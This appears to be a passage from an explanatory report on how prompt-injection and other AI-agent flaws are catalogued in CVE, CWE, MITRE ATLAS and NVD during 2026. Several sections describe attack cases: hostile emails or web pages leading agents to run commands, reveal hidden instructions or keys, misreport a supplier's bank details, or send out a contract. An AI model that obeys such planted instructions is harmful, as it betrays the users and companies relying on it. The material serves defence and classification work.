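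### How many CVE records cite CWE-1427

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVE records under the entry in mid-October 2026. In early December, CIRCL's similar page of the same name, in another database, listed 32. The number therefore grew by about two thirds in seven weeks, but from a very low base.

The records cover flaws of very different severity. These five come from the two lists, with scores on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale.

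| Product | What an attacker could do | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikunja veans, which connects a task manager to coding agents | Plant instructions for a colleague's coding agent in project and task text | 2.1 | 2.7.1 |
| OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product | Get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions | 5.3 | No fix listed |
| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | Get the agent to show passwords and keys that the tool normally masks | 5.9 | 0.8.6 |
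| Vibe-Trading, a financial agent | Run commands with full control of the system, through a document or web page that the agent reads | 8.7 | 0.1.7 |
| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | Run code on the agent's machine without the human approval it should need | 9.2 | 0.8.5 |

The Vibe-Trading record lists only CWE-1427 as the weakness, although according to its description the agent also ran commands without an allowlist or an approval step. The supplier could have prevented the worst of the damage by adding either one, regardless of how the model handled the hostile text. Someone who reads only the weakness type would look for the problem in the prompt.

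Another record, for Amazon's Kiro Web, lists both CWE-1427 and operating-system command injection for a flaw that mattered in combination with particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers didn't need to do anything.

Two of the ten records that CIRCL shows in full seem to have nothing to do with language models. One is a flaw in the IBM i operating system that could let a user's code run with administrator rights because of an "unqualified library call". The other lets an attacker hijack the order in which a Johnson Controls installer searches for files. Both would fit CWE-427, which covers programs that look for files in places an attacker can control, so somebody probably mistyped 427 as 1427. Without these two, the count falls to 30, and there may be similar mistakes among the 22 records not shown in full.

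Even so, the count almost certainly understates prompt injection. MITRE advises analysts to file some cases of indirect injection under other entries, and indirect injection is the main danger for an agent that reads strangers' text. Analysts do not follow this advice consistently, since the Vibe-Trading record uses CWE-1427 for such a case. An analyst could also reasonably classify an injection flaw under a parent entry or by its consequence. Microsoft's advisory describes EchoLeak as "AI command injection", which suggests CWE-77, but another analyst might file it under exposure of sensitive information.

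CWE-1427 has existed only since November 2024, and nobody has to reclassify older records. Some records have no weakness type. Many injection flaws also never get a CVE. For example, SalesBleed didn't get one, and OpenAI generally assigns none for flaws on its own servers. Maugeri's estimate of roughly 670 CVEs for attacks on the AI itself is uncertain and covers more than prompt injection, but it is so much higher than 32 that 32 is a poor measure of the problem.

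### How ATLAS describes attacks

MITRE ATLAS starts from the attacker. It borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, and has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is an aim that the attacker has at some stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out.
- A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and may have more specific sub-techniques.
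- A mitigation is a measure that makes one or more techniques harder.
- A case study tells a whole attack as a series of techniques.

A technique can serve more than one tactic. Most tactics come from ATT&CK, but a few are specific to AI, such as gaining access to a model.

Anyone can propose a case study to MITRE's ATLAS team, which reviews submissions before publishing them. Many come from security companies and researchers. Each case study is either an incident, meaning a real attack on a system, or an exercise, in which researchers showed that an attack works. Since October 2024 MITRE has also run a scheme that lets organisations share AI incidents confidentially, because many victims won't describe an attack in public.

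In a 2024 exercise that resembles the office assistant's problem, researchers at Zenity sent an email that Microsoft 365 Copilot later retrieved when an employee asked for a supplier's bank details. Copilot presented the attacker's account as the supplier's, so an employee who trusted the answer would have paid the wrong party. No data left the company, so a rule about outgoing web addresses would not have helped.

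ATLAS began with attacks on machine learning models and expanded its coverage of agents later. In autumn 2025, MITRE and Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, and more followed in early 2026. The table lists some of them.

| Technique | Added | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | 2025 | Gets text into an agent's memory or conversation so that it affects later behaviour |
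| Modify AI Agent Configuration | 2025 | Changes an agent's settings so that the change lasts |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | 2025 | Finds out which tools and data an agent has |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | 2025 | Uses an agent's document search to find passwords and keys |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 2025 | Takes data out through one of the agent's own tools |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | 2026 | Plants hostile content where an agent's tool will fetch it |
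| AI Agent Clickbait | 2026 | Lures a browsing agent into an unintended action on a web page |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 2026 | Makes an agent delete data with a tool it is allowed to use |

Memory poisoning has no CWE entry of its own, but it was easy to place in ATLAS, which requires only a description of what the attacker does. Researchers had already demonstrated the attack, so that description was available. Having only this requirement lets ATLAS grow quickly, but it also means that two techniques may differ only in which tool the agent uses.

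As a vendor, Zenity has an interest in which attacks ATLAS names, as vendors do with OWASP's lists. ATLAS reduces the problem a little by labelling each technique as feasible in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or used in a real attack, which a buyer can check before paying for protection. Neither the label nor the number of case studies shows how common a technique is, because ATLAS can only include what researchers choose to demonstrate or victims choose to report.

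### One hijacking in both catalogues

Suppose again that a stranger's email makes release 4.1 of the office assistant find the supplier contract and send it out. ATLAS breaks the attack into steps.

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions in the email | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect |
| The assistant uses its file search for the attacker | Collection | Data from AI Services |
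| The assistant sends the contract to the stranger | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The company's security team can use this to plan its monitoring and tests. It might look for a file search soon after an outside email enters the prompt, or run a harmless imitation of the third step to see whether anything stops it. The table stays the same whichever assistant the company uses.

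CWE classifies the supplier's mistake, and an analyst has to choose between two entries. CWE-1427 fits because the stranger's text and the developer's instructions shared a prompt, although MITRE's advice about third-party sources casts some doubt on it. CWE-1426 fits because the software sent the model's message without checking it against any policy. CWE-1426 is the better main classification because it describes the mistake that the supplier corrected in release 4.2, which asks the employee before sending a file outside the company. The model in release 4.2 may still obey a hostile email, so a record that cited only CWE-1427 could wrongly suggest that the supplier had solved prompt injection.

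No official link connects CWE and MITRE ATLAS. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, has a page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, but its sections for related attacks and defences are empty. The company therefore has to match the supplier's mistake to the attacker's steps itself.

If the assistant had instead sent the contract to the wrong Martin by mistake, ATLAS would not apply, because there was no attack. CWE-1426 would still apply, and the check in release 4.2 would give the employee a chance to notice the wrong address.

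## Keeping vulnerability records accurate as reports multiply

Suppose the CVE list has a record of the flaw in release 4.1 of the office assistant. Few customers will read it. Most companies rely on a scanner, a program that compares published records with a list of the software on their machines. The scanner needs each record to have the right details in a form it can process. More than 17,000 new records were published in November 2026.

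### What enrichment adds

Enrichment means adding severity scores, standard product names and weakness types to a CVE record after publication. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, has done much of this work. Its systems copy each new record within about an hour, and analysts then enrich it, as Poireault explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026).

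The product name is the most important part of a record for a scanner. A supplier may use one name for a product on its website and another in the CVE record, so NVD's analysts add a name from Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard naming scheme for hardware, operating systems and applications. If a record has no CPE name, a scanner that relies on those names can't match it to an installed program, and the customer sees the same result as if the flaw didn't exist. A missing severity score can also hide a flaw if the customer has set the scanner to show only flaws scored 7 or higher.

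Vague product data causes false alarms, so it helped that NVD narrowed the product in GitLab's record for CVE-2024-3303 to the affected edition.

CISA adds its own data through a project called Vulnrichment, including SSVC values like those in GitLab's record. These values help only once a company knows it has the product. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) treats CVE, CPE and Vulnrichment as parts of one confusing system, which is fair, since a customer may need all three to deal with a single flaw.

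### NIST's new priorities

On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that NVD would stop trying to enrich every record. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the records that NVD now handles first:

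- flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as defined under a 2021 executive order

NVD still includes all records that don't meet NIST's criteria, but marks them as lowest priority and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. Anyone can request enrichment by email. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws. It also stopped scheduling work on its backlog of records from before March 1, 2026.

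NIST will no longer routinely add a severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. Customers will therefore normally see only the supplier's score, without a second opinion like the one NVD gave on GitLab's flaw. But according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security newsletter, an inspector general's audit found that NIST's scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time. Two assessors who disagree on one CVSS question will usually get different scores, so the low agreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, but it does suggest that a second score was less useful than it seemed. The audit also found that about 80% of submissions already had a score when they arrived.

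### Whether agent frameworks miss out

Some AI agents may fall within NIST's priority groups. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists types of critical software such as identity and access systems, operating systems and container environments. An agent framework is none of these, but a web browser with a built-in agent could qualify as a browser. NIST's underlying definition also covers software designed to run with elevated privileges, which describes some agents.

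The group for federal software probably covers more agent products. US agencies use Microsoft 365, so a flaw in its Copilot assistant should qualify, as would a flaw in any coding agent that an agency has bought. Outsiders can't check this for each product because NIST's notice doesn't list the software that agencies use.

The claim is therefore probably true of most agent projects but false for many of the most widely used ones. A flaw in a hobbyist's MCP server, or in a small product such as the Vibe-Trading financial agent, would get priority only if an agency used the software or attackers exploited the flaw. Records for such flaws are also the most likely to be incomplete from the start, because MITRE often leaves out details when it assigns identifiers for small suppliers. A company that builds on small frameworks needs to check the frameworks' own advisories as well as its scanner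 results.

In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising NVD with AI and automation, with answers due by October 13. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE system. They think faster analysts alone won't solve the problem.

### How many records there are

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts published CVE records by month. Its figures add up to 47,801 for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to December 5. Counts vary slightly by source. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by November 13, while the website CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

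All the main forecasts for 2026 were too low.

| Forecast | Date | Records expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST, headline figure | February | More than 50,000 |
| FIRST, median | February | 59,427 |
| Jerry Gamblin | April | 70,135 |
| FIRST, revised | June | About 66,000 |
| Forecast reported with CISA's reform plans | Autumn | 96,000 |

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecast more than 50,000 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, the year's total passed 50,000 in August and 70,000 in September. The total is still within FIRST's interval, but if records continue at November's pace, the year will end at about 124,000, above the interval.

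The surge came later than some reports suggest. In the May *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) found publications running 46% above FIRST's February forecast, but he gives that forecast as 43,757, well below the median FIRST published. Spread evenly over the year, that median implies about 19,800 records by the end of April, close to the 20,293 Gamblin counted. The monthly count then tripled between April and November.

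The growth in the two periods also has different explanations. Gamblin attributes most of the early growth to cataloguing. GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it gave CVE identifiers to flaws it had already listed under its own numbers. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837 because it assigned identifiers to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Neither change means that software got worse. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes the later growth mainly to AI-assisted searching. No single company dominates. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total.

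Some records also describe bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, notes that the Linux kernel team, the third-largest source of CVEs in 2025, assigns identifiers knowing that some will turn out not to be vulnerabilities. The team reasons that any kernel bug might affect security. This is cautious, but it makes the CVE total a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities attackers can exploit.

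In November MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An old system caused the errors, and MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. The errors probably have little effect on yearly totals, since MITRE published only about 6% of CVE records in early 2026. They matter more to anyone measuring how long a supplier's customers waited for a record.

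### The July 2026 forum

On July 30, 2026, the CVE Program held an online forum on vulnerabilities found with AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, including researchers, software maintainers, suppliers, CNAs, government staff and customers, according to notes by the CVE Program (2026). The organisers polled hundreds of them about their work.

The poll is useful as a record of people's experiences, but it can't measure how common each problem is. People chose to attend, and those struggling with reports had more reason to. Nearly half helped receive and check reports, and 44% helped assign or publish CVEs, but only 17% said their main role was managing vulnerabilities within an organisation. The organisers asked people to answer from direct experience, treated the poll as a beta test and planned a broader survey.

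Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many were duplicates. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Others were false. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, described reports citing files and functions that did not exist in the project. Ayala's team is developing a tool that checks for such references before a maintainer reads the report.

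Bad reports have become harder to recognise. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), said that "AI slop" filled the first four months of the year, after which most reports were valid. The remaining false reports can be so convincing that maintainers find it easier to "fix" the supposed flaw than to disprove it, which can lead to a CVE record for a vulnerability that never existed.

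Automation greatly helped some participants, who used AI to draft records, reproduce flaws, translate reports and find the right person to contact. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. Researchers generally reported more benefit than customers and maintainers, and open-source maintainers saw little reduction in manual work. This is unsurprising, because AI lets researchers produce more reports, and volunteer maintainers have to decide what to do about each one.

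How well AI writes vulnerability records depends on the task. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that language models are better at deciding whether code has a flaw than at choosing its exact CWE entry. They often choose the wrong entry within the right family of weaknesses. For a flaw like GitLab's, a model might recognise some kind of command injection but miss the entry for prompt injection. Okeke concluded that models can narrow the choice but should not make it alone. The study used NVD data as its answer key, and that data contains mistakes, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

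Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that models tend to exaggerate a vulnerability's severity when asked for a number, but may be more accurate if they answer each CVSS question using its definition. People can then check the individual answers.

### Whether more records mean more risk

Gamblin told the forum that the CVE list exists to give flaws names, so its growth is not in itself a disaster. An old flaw in a little-used component does not become more dangerous when it gets a number. In the May update, Gamblin forecast that less than 1% of records from GitHub and VulnCheck, the two CNAs behind most of the early growth, would need prompt action. A record meets that standard if CISA lists the flaw as exploited or if EPSS, the statistical model of future exploitation, puts the chance of exploitation above 10%. FIRST drew a similar conclusion in June, advising that teams that sort flaws by exploitability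 should not need to hire in proportion to the total number of CVEs (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*).

This evidence mostly predates the surge, and more recent figures are less comforting. Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's finding that the exploited share of vulnerabilities has stayed at about 1.4%. Since the total has doubled, that means twice as many exploited flaws.

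Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The monthly average rose by about 67%, while the monthly number of records rose by about 79% over the same period, by Epoch AI's count. On these figures, exploited vulnerabilities have increased almost as fast as recorded ones, although the number exploited is small and attacks on recent ones may still come to light.

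Gamblin's argument is still right about most individual records. A company that treated all 17,000 records from November as urgent would fix very little of importance. But somebody has to sort them, and the small number that need prompt action is growing too.

### CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities

Severity scores alone don't narrow the choice much. In November, 7,995 new records were rated High or Critical, about 46% of the total. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue had only 1,587 entries on May 1, 2026, or about one in 200 of the CVEs that EPSS scored that day. CISA adds a flaw when it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and users can take a clear action, such as installing an update.

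If a company's scanner finds 400 flaws and three are on the list, those three should normally come first, even if others have higher scores. EPSS can then help the company order the rest, along with its own knowledge of which machines outsiders can reach. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA told a conference in August that security managers also need to persuade their superiors that never patching some flaws is an option, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

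The list does contain agent products. In May 2025, CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a missing login check in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. The flaw let outsiders run code on the server. Attackers could exploit this ordinary software flaw without getting a model to follow hostile instructions.

Hijacking flaws are much less likely to qualify for CISA's list. SalesBleed has no CVE identifier, so CISA could not list it even if attacks came to light. EchoLeak has no known victims and required no action from customers. If a hijacked assistant sends out a contract and nobody notices, CISA has no evidence to act on. A company can use the list to find urgent flaws in its agent software, but an agent's absence from the list isn't evidence that the agent is safe.

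Other organisations also keep lists of exploited vulnerabilities. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, combines the lists from CISA, VulnCheck, the EU and Luxembourg's CIRCL, and counted 674 new entries in the first eight months of 2026. It warns against dividing this count by the number of new CVEs, partly because the number of CVE records has grown as more organisations gained the right to publish them.

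### Letting AI companies assign identifiers

An AI company that finds thousands of flaws in other suppliers' software would normally have to ask other CNAs for the identifiers. The CVE Program is testing a new role that lets such companies assign some themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary CNA status for this. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) dates Anthropic's designation to July 28. OpenAI already assigned identifiers for its own products under a separate role.

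The CVE Program requires participants to provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They must also identify the product by its repository or download, give the affected versions in usable form, and choose a weakness type. By following these rules, participants would supply much of the information that NVD no longer adds to every record. Given Okeke's results, the weakness type may need the most human attention.

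Before assigning an identifier, a participant has to check whose responsibility the flaw is.

| Supplier of the flawed product | What the AI company may do |
|---|---|
| Is a CNA, or appears on the CVE Program's partner list under another CNA | May not assign an identifier |
| Has a policy that directs reports to another CNA | Must work with that CNA first, unless its terms make this impossible |
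| Is not a CNA | Must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and may assign and publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has |

If OpenAI found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, Microsoft would therefore assign the identifier. The 72-hour rule would apply to a flaw in a hobbyist's MCP server, and three days is short for a volunteer who may be on holiday. The rule protects customers from a supplier that never answers, but it also means the AI company will probably write many of the records about small projects.

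No one has to publish the flaw when the 72 hours end. Participants must still notify the supplier before disclosure and avoid exposing users to attack before a fix exists. Their own policies determine how long they wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's usual wait from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for others. A shorter wait makes sense if attackers can find the same flaw with similar models. It is also harder for suppliers to meet, since two of Microsoft's fixes for the ReLeak attacks on Copilot took about three months.

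The CVE Program also wants participating AI companies not to assign identifiers to flaws that outsiders could reach only in an unsupported setup or in one with no real-world relevance to security. Where feasible, the company should propose a fix, unless the maintainer doesn't want one. These rules address complaints from the forum that reports ignored how people use a product and that finders left all the repair work to maintainers.

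The pilot runs for six months and ends with a review of its results, risks, workload and value to people who use CVE records. If the period began with Anthropic's designation, the review is due around the end of January 2027. The program could then extend, change or end the arrangement, but its rules set no target for accuracy or for the share of disputed records. Without one, the reviewers may find it hard to tell whether 5,000 records were useful or burdensome. Having people outside the AI companies check a random sample would help, because a company that sells models for finding flaws benefits from a high count.

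### One catalogue or several

The growth in records came soon after the funding scare of April 2025, which ended when CISA extended MITRE's contract by 11 months. Socket's *CISA extends MITRE contract* criticised the extension for leaving the system "in limbo", with no plan for what would follow.

Funding for the CVE program now looks more secure. *Policy Pulse* reports that the program became a protected budget line in January 2026, and Cerkovnik said in April that its contracts and funding were secure (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). In September CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era", which *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as an effort to improve CVE data while volumes rise. The plan covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records (O'Flaherty,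 *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, 2026).

Katie Noble, a board member who works for Intel, said in August that she did not think the CVE program was "capable of keeping up at this point". Lisa Olson of Microsoft said that most regulators still wanted CVE as the standard, but that a competitor could replace it if it did not "rise to the moment".

Europe has two alternatives. ENISA runs the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which gives entries its own numbers but builds on CVE identifiers. The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which CIRCL started in 2025, lets participating organisations number vulnerabilities without getting identifiers from a central body. GCVE reserves a prefix for existing CVE identifiers so that they fit into the same scheme.

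The best argument for having several catalogues is that one contract, one government or one overloaded office could otherwise stop the whole system. A second catalogue can also accept findings that the first rejects, which would help with some agent flaws, and publish sooner when a CNA is slow to answer.

Disagreement between catalogues causes problems, however. Suppose one catalogue lists the office assistant's flaw as fixed in release 4.2, while another lists 4.2 as still affected because the model continues to obey hostile emails. Two companies running 4.2 would get opposite results if their scanners used different catalogues. A company that used both might count the flaw twice, unless somebody had recorded that the two catalogue numbers referred to the same flaw. Maintaining these links takes the same kind of skilled work that NVD already can't finish.

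Officials at the August conferences played down this danger. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA said that the EUVD did not duplicate the CVE Program's work, and Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft saw no present risk of two separate systems. SC Media (2026) reports that Noble and other experts expect close coordination to prevent fragmentation. Their view is reasonable as long as the catalogues share identifiers. But because the EUVD relies on CVE identifiers, it would be a weak substitute if the CVE Program stopped issuing them. GCVE could continue because it can number new flaws independently, but that independence also means it could more easily drift from the CVE list.
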